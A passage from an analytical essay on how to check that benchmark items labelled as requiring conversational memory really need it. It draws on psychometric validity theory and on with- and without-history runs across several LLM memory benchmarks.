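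Zheng and colleagues also tested their system without access to its previous query. On one collection of conversations, the share in which it got every query right fell from 28.7% to 23.9%, while its accuracy on single questions hardly changed (56.4% with the previous query and 56.5% without). With the previous query, the system followed one correct answer with another 278 times, compared with 254 times without it. But it recovered from a mistake less often, 106 times compared with 128, because a system that copies from its previous query also copies the errors in it.

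In EnterpriseMem-Bench, the author's values may interrupt this chain of errors. GPT-5 mini failed 95 first turns in condition B, and only 90 sessions consist of a single question, so at least 5 of those failures were in longer sessions. The model still answered all third turns correctly. Perhaps the failed queries named the right company and years and were wrong only in their format, or perhaps the lookup supplied the right values anyway. The lookup might also carry values directly from turn 1 to turn 9, but Tummalapenta and Addanki don't specify whether it searches only the two recent turns or everything the system has saved from the session. Without the missing run, nobody can tell how much of the success at turn 9 comes from copied queries and how much from the lookup.

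The other results don't suggest that distance matters either. Accuracy in condition B doesn't decline steadily as conversations get longer. It lies between 62% and 70% at turn 5 and rises to between 83% and 99% at turn 6, so the content of the question seems to matter more than its position. Accuracy falls to between 30% and 50% at turn 10, but only 20 sessions get that far. For the Claude models, extending the window from two turns to five changed accuracy by between −6.3 and +1.2 points, depending on the model and database. At turn 9, even the five-turn window reaches back only to turn 4, so it would miss anything turn 9 needed from turn 1. Retrieval of older turns could reach turn 1, but adding it lowered accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of Claude model and database.

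A question depends on a distant turn only if the conversation has moved to another subject in between. Suppose the user asks about Apple, then spends three turns on Microsoft, and then asks, "What were the first company's liabilities?" A system limited to the last two turns would have only queries about Microsoft, so it couldn't copy the information it needs. Zheng and colleagues thought it odd for a user to shift back and forth like this and designed their system on the assumption that people don't. A benchmark meant to test long memory has to include such returns deliberately and record, for each one, how far back the latest copy of the needed information is.

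## What measurement theory asks of a built-in label

Psychologists designed difficulty into test questions long before anyone tested a language model. An intelligence test might hide two rules in one puzzle and four in another, on the theory that four rules strain memory more. But test makers have traditionally not accepted a design as proof of difficulty, so the designer had to show that people failed the four-rule puzzle more often. *A Theoretical Framework for the Study of Item Difficulty and Discrimination* (1987), a report from the testing organisation ETS, describes difficulty as a statistical concept that depends on how examinees perform, not on properties of the item.

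### Two kinds of evidence

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson separated two questions about what a test measures. The first, construct representation, concerns the mental processes, strategies and knowledge people use to solve an item. Researchers study it by changing a feature of the item and checking whether performance changes as their theory predicts. The second, nomothetic span, concerns how scores on the whole test relate to other measures, so it includes convergent and discriminant validity.

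A test that appears to measure a skill can still fail on construct representation if people solve it another way. Many spatial tests ask people to imagine folding a flat pattern into a cube, but some people describe the pattern in words and compare features instead. Embretson (1996), in *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, compared a traditional folding test with one whose wrong answers she had designed so that this shortcut would not rule them out. She randomly assigned 209 students to take one of the two tests first, then eight tests of spatial and verbal ability, and concluded that the new design substantially reduced the influence of verbal ability. That conclusion relies on a statistical model that separates verbal from spatial skill, because the raw correlations with a test of translating symbols into language were almost the same, at 0.44 for the new test and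 0.41 for the old one.

The n-back task is a closer precedent for a "requires memory" label. People watch a sequence of letters and judge whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the sequence B–K–B, the last letter is a match when n is 2 but not when n is 3. The designer sets the memory load by choosing n before anyone takes the test.

In *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task* (2007), Kane, Conway and colleagues gave 132 students 2-back and 3-back tasks that included lures, letters that match a recent letter at the wrong distance, like the second B in R–B–B when n is 2. Both the size of n and the lures affected performance. The students were worse at telling matches from non-matches when n was 3, and lures caused more false alarms at both values of n.

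The students also took an operation span test, an established measure of working memory. They checked equations while memorising words, then recalled the words in order. None of the eight 2-back measures correlated significantly with span, and only two of the eight 3-back measures did, at 0.22 and 0.17. Kane and colleagues conclude that the two tasks share only 2% to 5% of their variance.

Unreliable scores are a poor explanation for this, because 3-back performance correlated with a test of abstract reasoning at up to 0.42. Span accounted for about 11% of the differences in reasoning scores on its own and 7% after controlling for n-back, so the two tasks mostly predicted different parts of reasoning.

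One possible explanation is that people have to recognise a letter in n-back, but recall words without a cue in span tasks. Kane and colleagues cite a study by Shelton, Metzger and Elliott in which people had to recall the earlier item in an n-back task, and scores on that version correlated with span at about 0.50. Both versions of n-back require memory in the everyday sense, but they seem to draw on different abilities.

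Similarly, two benchmarks could correctly label their questions "requires memory" and still rank models very differently. In one, a model answering "Which year was higher?" can copy the company and the years from a query a few lines up in its prompt. The other might require a model to find one relevant remark among thousands of old messages.

Correlations are also harder to interpret for models than for people. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, that the set of available models changes quickly, and that a model's size strongly affects its performance on most tasks. In one study of 591 models that Kearns reviews, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a single general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Scores on two memory benchmarks could therefore correlate just because large models do well on both. Tummalapenta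 and Addanki tested five models on EnterpriseMem-Bench, far too few to separate memory from general ability with correlations. Experiments that change the items or the available history are a more promising way to check a built-in label.

### Difficulty as a sum of design features

In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed a way to test a whole set of design claims at once, the linear logistic test model. It starts from the assumption that a person's chance of solving an item depends on the gap between the person's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, β:

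P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Fischer's addition was to make the difficulty of item j a weighted sum of its design features:

β(j) = q(j,1) × η(1) + q(j,2) × η(2) + … + q(j,K) × η(K) + a constant.

Here q(j,k) is the amount of feature k that the designer put into item j, and η(k) is how much each unit of that feature adds to the difficulty. The designer fixes the q values in advance, but the weights η(k) are estimated from people's answers. A feature the designer thought was demanding may turn out to have a weight of zero.

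Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, report a similar analysis of 150 puzzles in which people work out the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. They estimated each puzzle's difficulty from young adults' answers, then tried to predict it from the puzzle's design. The main feature was memory load, a count of how many relationships a solver would have to try before reaching the ones the puzzle uses. Memory load and the number of separate elements together explained 57.5% of the variation in difficulty. Visual details such as distorted shapes added less than 4 percentage points.

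Memory load had the largest effect. Each extra unit added about 0.2 to a puzzle's difficulty, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to about 45%. This is good evidence for a built-in label, but there is less of it than 150 puzzles would normally provide. The puzzles came from only 30 structures, with five variants each, and the two main features are the same for all five variants of a structure. A benchmark made from templates has the same limitation.

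When each feature is a skill that an item either needs or doesn't, the q values are all 1 or 0. They form a table called a Q-matrix, with one row for each item and one column for each skill. "Requires memory" can be one of the columns. The table below shows an example with three questions from the Apple conversation and one invented question that interrupts it. The last column records position, which may also affect difficulty but is not a skill.

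| Question | Look up a figure | Compare figures | Requires memory | Later turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Show Apple revenue for 2022 and 2023." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Which year was higher?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Now focus on the newer year. What was net income?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Show Microsoft's cash for 2021." (invented) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A weighted sum isn't quite right when an item requires a particular skill, because it lets high ability in other skills make up for lacking that one. For example, no amount of skill at SQL reveals which company the user meant. Yang and Embretson also describe a stricter model, in which a person who has every skill an item needs gets it right except for an occasional slip, and a person who lacks one can only get it right by guessing.

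They tried this approach on four of the puzzle structures. Their theory of which skills build on which allows only 8 of the 16 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and 88.6% of 818 young adults produced one of those 8. A model with a single error rate for all four puzzles fitted the data acceptably.

For a memory label, the guessing rate is a model's accuracy on flagged items without the history, and the slip rate is its failure rate on those items with the history. In EnterpriseMem-Bench, the guessing rate was 3.2% across the five models, and the slip rate ranged from 10% to 24% depending on the model. Researchers can delete the history a model sees, which makes the label much easier to test than in studies of people, where they have to infer who has a skill from the answers.

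### Two columns that are always equal

Without questions like the one in the last row of the table, the "requires memory" and "later turn" columns would be identical, as they are in EnterpriseMem-Bench, and the data would determine only the sum of their two weights. This matters because later questions can be harder for reasons unrelated to memory, such as users looking up figures first and comparing them afterwards.

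Suppose opening questions have a difficulty of 0, flagged later questions have a difficulty of 3, and the model's ability is 0. Many explanations fit these values.

| | Memory explains everything | Position explains most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "requires memory" | 3 | 1 |
| Weight of "later turn" | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted success on flagged later questions | 5% | 5% |
| Predicted success on later questions that stand alone | 50% | 12% |

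The explanations make the same predictions for every question in the benchmark, so a thousand more conversations from the same templates wouldn't help to choose between them. A few dozen later questions that stand alone would probably help.

Comparing runs with and without memory partly shows whether questions are hard because they need memory or because they come later. If later questions were simply harder, supplying the history wouldn't remove that difficulty. In EnterpriseMem-Bench, the flagged questions were nearly impossible without memory but slightly easier than the opening ones with it, so their position can't explain much of the difficulty. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of remembering particular facts from the general benefit of seeing earlier turns.

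### What has to cause the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler standard than most validity theory does. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the liquid expand. A correlation between two tests isn't enough, since both could depend on something else, such as model size.

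The standard applies validity to the test itself, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues apply it to the claims people make from the test's scores. Either way, "this score measures memory" is a causal claim, so the difference matters less here than it sounds, though it does require a benchmark's author to specify which attribute they mean.

One candidate is access to the earlier information. Deleting the history changes only the model's access, so a large drop in accuracy is direct evidence that access affects the score. But people usually want to compare how well different models use their history. If every model receives the same history, differences in their scores must come from something else, which may or may not be memory. For instance, extended thinking raised the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with the same memory. It may have helped the model work out what the user was referring to, or write better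 SQL. Only the first would count as better use of memory.

A test that meets the standard of Borsboom and colleagues would change the quality of memory while keeping the model fixed. For example, a researcher could delete a random 10%, then 20%, then 30% of a system's stored turns. If the flagged score measures memory, it should fall steadily, while the score on later questions that stand alone should hardly change.

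### What an average gain can hide

Many memory benchmarks report a single number, the average improvement when models receive the history. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *RealCompanion* that this number can't show how much memory matters unless one also knows which items need it. Their items are messages that ten people sent to an AI companion, and most of these messages need nothing from the distant past.

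The proof is short. Take a collection of N items and write π for the demand rate, the share of items that need earlier information. Then πN items need it, and their average gain from the history is γ₁. The other (1 − π)N items don't need it, and their average gain is γ₀. The total gain is πNγ₁ + (1 − π)Nγ₀. Dividing by N gives the average gain, Δ:

Δ = πγ₁ + (1 − π)γ₀.

The second term contains the general benefit of history. In the earlier invented example, flagged items gained 60 points and unflagged items gained 8. The table shows how the average changes with the mix of items.

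| Demand rate | Contribution of items that need memory | Contribution of other items | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 50% | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| 5% | 3 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

The model and the effect of memory are the same in every row. At a demand rate of 5%, nearly three quarters of the average gain comes from items that don't need memory.

The effect was even stronger in Behnam and colleagues' experiment. They had a model reply to each message after seeing either the three preceding messages or the messages recorded as relevant. A judge model then compared each reply with a reference reply on a scale from 0 to 2. In a random sample of messages, where the demand rate was 3.4%, the recorded messages raised the average score by 0.108. Items that needed memory contributed only 0.004 of this. The rest came from other items, because the recorded messages included recent ones that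 the reference reply had used.

The sample contained only 40 items that needed memory, so the estimate of their gain is rough, but this hardly affects the conclusion. Even if each had gained the maximum of 2 points, they would have contributed 0.068, less than the 0.104 from the other items. A more serious weakness is that the two prompts also introduced the messages with different headings, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the heading from that of the messages.

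The proposition also limits what we can infer from an average gain. If scores run from 0 to G, then πγ₁, the contribution of the items that need memory, can lie anywhere between (Δ − G)/2 and (Δ + G)/2. For an average gain of 20 points on a 100-point scale, that range is −40 to 60. The extremes are implausible. To reach 60, the history would have to turn 60% of the items from wrong to right and the other 40% from right to wrong. If we assume that history doesn't lower the average in either group, the range shrinks to a much more plausible 0 to 20, but memory could still account for all of the gain or none of it.

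### When every item needs memory

Behnam and colleagues also discuss collections whose authors wrote every item to need earlier information. The demand rate is then 100%, leaving no items to estimate γ₀ from. They argue that no amount of extra data from such a collection can identify the effect of memory, and call the limitation "structural".

The proposition that identifying πγ₁ requires a demand rate strictly between 0 and 1 is too strong. If π is 1, the second term vanishes, as the paper concedes, and the average gain Δ equals γ₁, the gain on items that need memory. This is what the author of the benchmark wanted to know, and anyone who knows that the rate is 1 can read it off the average. Such a collection can't provide γ₀, the gain on items that don't need memory.

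Whether that matters depends on the question. A company that wants to know how badly its assistant would handle follow-up questions without history needs only γ₁. A researcher who wants to know how much of the gain comes from remembering particular facts and how much from seeing examples of the right format needs a comparison group. Even then, subtracting γ₀ works only if the general benefit is about the same for both groups of items.

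A demand rate below 100% isn't enough either. EnterpriseMem-Bench formally meets the condition in the proposition, but its unflagged questions are all opening questions, so it provides no useful estimate of γ₀.

A collection in which every item needs memory also can't test whether a system recognizes when memory isn't needed. Searching memory before every reply would always be right on these items. With ordinary users, a system that does this might bring up last month's job interview when someone only asked for a recipe.

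The reply also assumes that the labels are right. If the author is mistaken about some items, π is not really 1, and the average again mixes two kinds of gain. Another result in *RealCompanion*, Proposition 1, describes how labelling errors affect a demand rate. Let π° be the true rate, r the share of memory-dependent items that the labels catch, and ε the share of other items that they flag by mistake. The measured rate is

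π = π°r + (1 − π°)ε.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 messages need memory. A labeller who catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 24 messages correctly and about 10 by mistake, so nearly 30% of the flags are wrong. If the real gain is 60 points for messages that need memory and 8 for the rest, the flagged group will show a gain of only about 45. Behnam and colleagues argue that flagged items are almost all genuine when ε is small, but ε has to be small compared with the demand rate, which in their case is only a few percent.

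Built-in labels have an advantage here. If 780 of 1,000 questions need memory, the same 1% error rate produces about 2 wrong flags, which would hardly affect the result. When an author writes most questions to need memory, a few mistakes do little harm unless they are concentrated in a template that the script copies many times.

### Conditions for a usable label

Behnam and colleagues list seven conditions that a collection should meet before anyone draws conclusions from its labels. Four are especially relevant to the label "requires memory".

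Authors should check that each item's record is sufficient instead of assuming it. Otherwise the reference answer may depend on information missing from the record, and a system will lose points for not having it. In *RealCompanion*, a model wrote each reference reply from the recorded context alone, which makes the context sufficient by construction. This solves the scoring problem, but it doesn't show that the record contains everything a good reply would need, because if the record omitted an important message, the reference reply couldn't draw on it either.

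The needed information should also lie outside what the system can already see. Whether a question requires memory therefore depends on the window the system is given. The last question of the long Apple session, for example, requires memory if the system sees only that question, but not if it also sees the last two turns and their queries. Behnam and colleagues found that in 154 of the 404 cases they had recorded as needing memory, what the message referred to was already visible, so they report their main results both with and without those cases.

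When a check refutes a label, the authors should remove it and reset everything they derived from it. In *RealCompanion*, checks can remove a claimed link to the past but never add one, so checking errors can only make memory look rarer than it is. The first version of its labels deleted refuted evidence but kept the record of where that evidence was supposed to be, which left some items with contradictory labels. EnterpriseMem-Bench has no step at which a test result could remove a flag, so the flag would stay even if each model's single success on the fifth turn were on the same question.

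Finally, a collection needs at least one group of items that its authors chose without considering whether answering them requires memory, because only such a group can show how common that requirement is. The share of flagged questions in EnterpriseMem-Bench reflects how many follow-ups the author put into each template, so a company can't use it to predict how often its own analysts will ask questions that depend on earlier ones.

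## Running each item with and without the history

The most direct way to check a memory label is to run the item with and without the earlier information, and keep the item only if a model succeeds with the information and fails without it. Success with the information is evidence that it is sufficient, and failure without it is evidence that it is necessary. Tummalapenta and Addanki ran EnterpriseMem-Bench both ways but didn't use the results to remove any flags. Other authors include an item only if it passes this check.

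### How DolphinBench verifies a task

*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) tests whether an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, uses what it has learned about its user. It has 200 tasks for each of three fictional people: Morgan, who runs a startup; Alex, an infrastructure engineer; and Riley, a product manager. Each person has a simulated history of 3,400 to 5,128 messages to the agent over several years, or about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The agent works through the whole history before it receives any tasks.

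One of Morgan's tasks is "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The request gives the drink and size but not the café. In a January message, Morgan wrote "still doing blue bottle if i'm out early enough." To pass, the agent must successfully place an order from Blue Bottle. A program checks that the order succeeded, and a language model checks that it was from Blue Bottle.

Each label is initially fixed by construction: a language model proposes the task from facts in the history and specifies which facts the task needs and what would be missing or wrong without them. Rathi and colleagues then test the proposal by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna attempt the task twice with the original messages that contain the needed facts and twice without them. The request, the tools and the records in the simulated apps stay the same. Both attempts with the messages must pass every check,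 and both attempts without them must fail.

A faulty tool could also cause a failure without the messages, making a defective task look as if it needed memory. Attempts with the messages would reveal a tool that never works but could miss one that works only some of the time. Rathi and colleagues therefore inspect the runs to check that missing information caused the failures. They revise tasks that don't pass and exclude those that never meet the conditions.

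Running each item with and without the history supports a label much better than an author's reading of the question does. But tasks were included only if they passed this test, so it would be circular to cite GPT-5.6-Luna's need for the history on all 600 tasks as evidence that the labels are right. The share of proposed tasks that failed, which Rathi and colleagues don't report, would be more informative, because the language model that wrote them had marked every one as needing the history. Labels fixed by construction would look reliable if 2% failed, but not if 40% did.

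### What two runs can rule out

Suppose the ordering app lists a few cafés, and an agent without the history guesses Blue Bottle 30% of the time. It fails a single run 70% of the time and two runs in a row 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the task has about an even chance of passing a two-run no-history check. In general, if the agent succeeds without the history with probability g, the task passes a k-run check with probability (1 − g)^k.

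| Chance of success without the history | Survives 2 runs | Survives 5 runs | Survives 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |

Revising failed tasks gives them more chances to pass. If the revision leaves the 30% guessing rate unchanged, a task with up to three tries will pass 87% of the time. But a good revision would lower the guessing rate, for example by adding more cafés to the app.

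The calculation assumes that the agent guesses independently in each run. If it always picks the first café on the list, the second run adds no information. A different model with a different habit might always pick Blue Bottle, and more runs of the first model wouldn't reveal that.

Two runs may still be enough for the benchmark as a whole. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposed tasks are impossible without the history and the other 100 can be guessed 30% of the time. If all 1,000 pass with the history, the check keeps the 900 and about 49 of the others. An agent without memory would then be expected to solve about 15 of the 949 remaining tasks, or 1.5%. This hardly affects the average score, but anyone relying on the label of a single task should run that task more often.

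Requiring two successes with the history also removes sound tasks. If the agent completes a sound task 80% of the time, it succeeds in both runs only 64% of the time, so the rule removes more than a third of such tasks. The remaining tasks will be easier for the verifying model than those originally proposed.

### The verifying model also competes

Rathi and colleagues then ranked three models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the verified tasks. The table shows the percentage of the 600 tasks that each model completed with different memory systems. Hermes and Claude Code are harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

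| Memory system | GPT-5.6-Luna (Hermes) | MiniMax M3 (Hermes) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in memory | 65.67 | 26.50 | 26.33 |
| Mem0 | 70.67 | 47.83 | 32.33 |
| Honcho | 68.50 | 47.33 | 35.83 |
| Hindsight | 69.50 | 41.00 | not reported |
| Supermemory | 59.17 | 20.00 | not reported |

GPT-5.6-Luna is far ahead, but the verification gave it an advantage. The benchmark includes only tasks that this model had already completed twice when given the right messages. The tasks were not filtered this way for MiniMax M3 or Claude Sonnet 5. Suppose two equally skilled models could each complete 80 of 100 proposed tasks with the history, but failed on different tasks. A benchmark verified with the first model would keep the 80 tasks it completed, including all 20 that the second model fails. The first could then score about 100%, but the second only 75%.

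The check without the history works slightly in the opposite direction, because it removes tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna can guess but keeps those that only other models can guess. This probably matters less, since most tasks need details that are hard to guess.

An oracle run for each of the other models would show how much of the gap comes from memory, but Rathi and colleagues report none. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 35.83% of the tasks at best. The published scores don't show whether, in most of the others, it failed to find the right messages or found them and then made a mistake in the email or the calendar entry. The missing runs should take fairly little compute, because they would skip the 500,000 tokens of history.

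Comparisons within one model are safer. MiniMax M3 completed 47.83% of tasks with Mem0 and 26.50% with its built-in memory. The model, harness and tasks were the same, so at least 21 points of its shortfall with built-in memory come from the memory system rather than a lack of skill at the tasks.

DolphinBench's three authors all work for Mem0, which makes the memory system of that name, and Mem0's *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026) describes DolphinBench as "Mem0's own new benchmark". Mem0 comes first with both models that run in Hermes, but it leads the runner-up by only 7 of 600 tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 3 with MiniMax M3, and either lead could easily be chance. With Claude Sonnet 5, it is 21 tasks behind Honcho. The verification gives Mem0 no obvious advantage, because that step supplied the original messages directly. However, the authors' choices about which facts to hide and how to phrase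 them could unintentionally favour one product. An outside group could test this by writing new tasks with the same procedure.

### Failures that remain when the model has the information

If a model fails an item when it has everything the item needs, missing memory can't be the cause, so oracle runs bear on specificity as well as sufficiency. A tester who looked only at the ordinary score would wrongly attribute every point lost in an oracle run to forgetting.

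*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest comparisons. It has 500 questions about facts scattered through a user's conversations with an assistant, such as how many musical instruments the user owns. In the oracle run, a model sees only the conversations that contain the evidence, while in the ordinary run it sees them among many unrelated ones, about 115,000 tokens in all. The table gives the results when the models took notes on each conversation before answering. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that a model that fails a question with only the evidence also fails it with the full history.

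| Model | Correct with evidence only | Correct with full history | Share of full-history failures that the evidence alone would not fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 64.0% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.8% | 28.6% | 21% |
| Phi-3 14B | 72.2% | 34.4% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 42.0% | 50% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 65.2% | 32.4% | 51% |

About four fifths of GPT-4o's failures with the full history come from having to find the evidence, compared with only about half for the two smallest models. The same question can therefore test mostly memory in one model and both memory and reasoning in another. These models are all from 2024, and current ones would probably lose fewer points when given only the evidence.

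The ceiling also depends on how the tester presents the evidence. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same evidence as plain text or in a structured format, with and without an instruction to take notes, and its accuracy varied by about 10 points. A model's failure on a question in one oracle run is therefore weak evidence that the question is faulty.

A tester can also correct the memory score for what a model fails to do with perfect information. Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, simulate users whose circumstances change over time, and ask multiple-choice questions that each depend on two or three facts about the user. They measure an upper bound for each model by supplying the true facts at the moment of the question. Then they calculate

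memory score = (accuracy − random accuracy) / (upper bound − random accuracy).

AMemGym's memory score places a model's accuracy on a scale from random guessing (0%) to its upper bound (100%), which is its accuracy when it is given the facts. If a model answers 45% of questions correctly, guessing would get 25%, and the upper bound is 85%, the memory score is 20/60, or 33%. All the models tested had upper bounds above 80%, but most fell below half of their upper bound as the conversations grew longer. Memory therefore accounts for most of the loss in AMemGym, although some models miss up to a fifth of the questions for other reasons.

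This correction applies only to the average and doesn't identify which failures had nothing to do with memory. To identify those, Cheng and colleagues also ask the assistant directly about each fact. If it knows every fact a question needs and still answers wrongly, they count a failure of use. One assistant, which kept its own notes on the conversation, failed to record the needed facts in 29.3% of cases and lost track of recorded facts in 24.2%. In another 11.8%, it knew the facts but answered wrongly. So nearly a fifth of its failures on questions designed to test memory had a cause other than memory.

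The shortfall tends to be larger when the model has to act. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced PraxisMemBench. An assistant serves one user through 25 sessions, and later requests omit preferences and procedures the user explained earlier. Results in the oracle condition varied widely by type of session.

| Kind of session | Success with oracle memory | Success with long context |
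|---|---|---|
| Questions about the past | 99.29% | 30.71% |
| Tasks that use tools | 83.90% | 21.46% |
| Tasks that produce an artifact | 77.42% | 30.26% |

The near-perfect score on questions suggests that the oracle memory contained what the assistant needed. The assistant still failed about one tool session in six and more than one artifact session in five. Strict scoring explains part of this, because one mistake can fail a whole session even though the assistant completed 93.59% of the steps in the tool sessions. On PraxisMemBench, the label "requires memory" is therefore highly specific for questions and much less so for tasks, although both depend on the same kind of history.

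### How much history to supply

DolphinBench's runs with history include only the relevant messages. A tester could include the entire history instead, and this choice can change which items pass.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 questions about a list of 455 numbered statements. When two statements conflict, the later one counts. For example, if an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, the correct answer is Kyd. The model was given each question twice, once with the full list and once with no list.

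| | Right with the full list | Wrong with the full list |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 19 | 0 |
| Wrong without it | 18 | 63 |

Only the 18 questions in the lower left would pass a check that requires the model to succeed with the history and fail without it. This model didn't need the history for the 19 questions it got right both times. All 19 are among the 26 questions whose answer never changes in the history, and the model probably knew those answers from its training. For the other 74 questions, an earlier statement contradicts the correct one, and the model got none of them right without the history.

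The 63 questions that the model got wrong both times are harder to interpret. They might be badly made or too hard for the model, or the model might have had trouble using the full list. To find out, Poikarayil and colleagues gave the model only the one statement that contained the answer, and it got 97 of the 100 questions right. A check based on this run would keep 78 questions instead of 18. So the great majority of the 63 were sound, and the difficulty lay in using the full list.

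They warn against reading the difference between the first two runs as the effect of memory, because the prompts also differed in their instructions. In an earlier experiment, their prompt encouraged the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure. Of the 74 questions with conflicting statements, the model answered only 28 when given just the correct statement, and replied "UNKNOWN" to the other 46. With different instructions and the same kind of evidence, it got 71 right. A tester who used the first prompt would have concluded that most of these questions can't be solved even with the needed information.

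A more careful experiment kept the prompt and the amount of text the same. The first version gave the model the correct statement and three unrelated ones, and the second replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74 correct answers out of 74 to 33, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 74 to 65. In every new error, the model chose the outdated fact. The correct statement was in the text each time, so a benchmark that counted these errors as forgetting would lead developers to improve search when the problem was recognising which fact was current.

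Supplying only the relevant information gives a cleaner test of the item, and a separate run with the full history can then show how well a system handles that history. If the item is meant to test updates, the relevant information should include outdated facts, because removing them also removes the difficulty the author built in.

### Checks with several models and with people

*MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) runs the check in several stages on two models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.2. Its 371 questions are about details in images that appeared earlier in a conversation, such as the number on a museum tag that someone later replaced. It looks for shortcuts by giving the models only the answer options, then the surrounding text without the images, then a very short caption in place of each image. For the oracle check, it gives the models the relevant parts of the conversation with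 the original images.

Each model answered every question four times, with the correct option in a different place each time. Guo and colleagues treated a question as having a shortcut only if both models got all four versions right. This rule protects sound questions from being rejected because of lucky guesses, but it lets many shortcuts through. If a shortcut gave each of the eight answers an independent 90% chance of being right, the question would be rejected only 43% of the time.

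The oracle check is also lenient. Guo and colleagues flagged a question only if neither model did better than chance, so a question that one model got right in two of the four versions could stay. This shows in the results. When GPT-5.4-mini had the relevant evidence and answered in its own words, it averaged 0.67 out of 1 on questions that needed a single piece of evidence, 0.60 on those that combined several, and 0.56 on those where later evidence replaced earlier evidence.

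The model's average score with the evidence, weighted by the number of questions of each kind, is about 0.62. The best memory system with the same model scored 0.49, which is 0.51 points short of a perfect score. About 0.38 of those points would still be missing if the system always found the right evidence. MemEye's scores are therefore much better for comparing memory systems than for measuring how much any of them has forgotten.

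Having people answer the same questions can help explain a shortfall like this. A question that people get right and the model gets wrong is probably sound, but if people also get it wrong, its wording or reference answer may be at fault. Three people answered a sample of the MemEye questions in multiple-choice form, given only the relevant evidence. They were almost always right when one piece of evidence was enough. On the questions with replaced evidence, their majority answer was right 81% of the time, and individuals averaged 77%.

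Guo and colleagues point out that people can misjudge which evidence is current, so the missing 19% isn't the share of faulty questions. They call the exercise a sanity check, which seems right given the small sample. The check would have been more useful if the annotators had explained each wrong answer, because their explanations could have separated careless errors from disagreement about what the evidence shows.

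### Calculating what a task needs

All these checks use the failures of particular models to infer that a task requires information from its history. For some artificial tasks, it is possible to calculate how much information is required without running any model. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) group all possible histories that call for the same future responses. If there are N groups, an agent must remember at least log₂ N bits to be sure of responding correctly, where one bit is enough to distinguish two possibilities.

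In one example, an agent has explored a program with a time-zone bug and must now choose which file to edit and which of two kinds of date to return. The six possible histories lead to only four pairs of answers, so the agent needs to remember log₂ 4 = 2 bits from its exploration and can forget the rest. Similarly, if Morgan's favourite café could be any of eight, the agent needs to remember 3 bits to order correctly every time.

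This much storage is mathematically necessary to guarantee success in every case, whatever model the agent uses, but an agent with less can still guess correctly in some cases. If all eight cafés were equally likely, an agent with no memory would be right one time in eight. It would fail both no-history runs 77% of the time, and the task would then pass the check. Real cafés are not equally likely, so an agent that knows which chains are popular could do better.

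Mehrotra and colleagues also built LACUNA, a generator of tasks whose steps depend on earlier results in known ways. They first give a model all the earlier results to check that it can do the calculation. Then they withhold a result and compare three ways of continuing. In one kind of task, four models had to recall a stored value that was no longer in the prompt.

| What the tester adds | Accuracy on the affected steps |
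|---|---|
| The missing result | 100% |
| Nothing | 11.3% |
| An irrelevant value of the same length | 0% |

DolphinBench has no control like LACUNA's irrelevant value. Including the relevant messages makes a prompt longer, and it also shows the agent how the user writes and what kinds of things the user cares about. Either difference might help a little. In LACUNA, adding an irrelevant value of the same length hurt performance, perhaps because the models mistook it for the answer, so the improvement from adding the missing result must come from its content.

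Models can often complete some LACUNA tasks without an earlier result that the calculation uses. When they had to find the larger of two earlier results, they were right 64.2% of the time with one missing, 71.4% with an irrelevant value, and 100% after the tester restored the missing one. The missing number often wasn't the larger one, so losing it didn't change the answer. Labeling every such step "requires an earlier result" would describe the calculation correctly, but in many cases a model could answer without that result.

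A chain of dependent steps creates another problem for specificity. In one run of 64 additions, a model made 45 errors. In 19 of them, a result it needed was missing. In the other 26, it correctly added numbers that were already wrong because of those earlier losses. A tester who looked only at the final scores would count all 45 as failures of memory.

These calculations are possible because the generator defines every history and every correct response. Nobody can list everything that Morgan might have written over several years, or what each message would imply about coffee. But the restoration test needs only one suspected piece of information and a suitable control, so DolphinBench could run it on its tasks.

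### Missing memory or an ambiguous request

Without the January message, many cafés could fill Morgan's request for a latte, and GPT-5.6-Luna fails whenever it chooses one other than Blue Bottle. Those failures show that the request doesn't specify the café, but memory may not be the only way to find out which one Morgan wants. A new human assistant would ask "Which café?" and get the order right. An agent that stopped to ask would fail this task, because the check requires a completed order.

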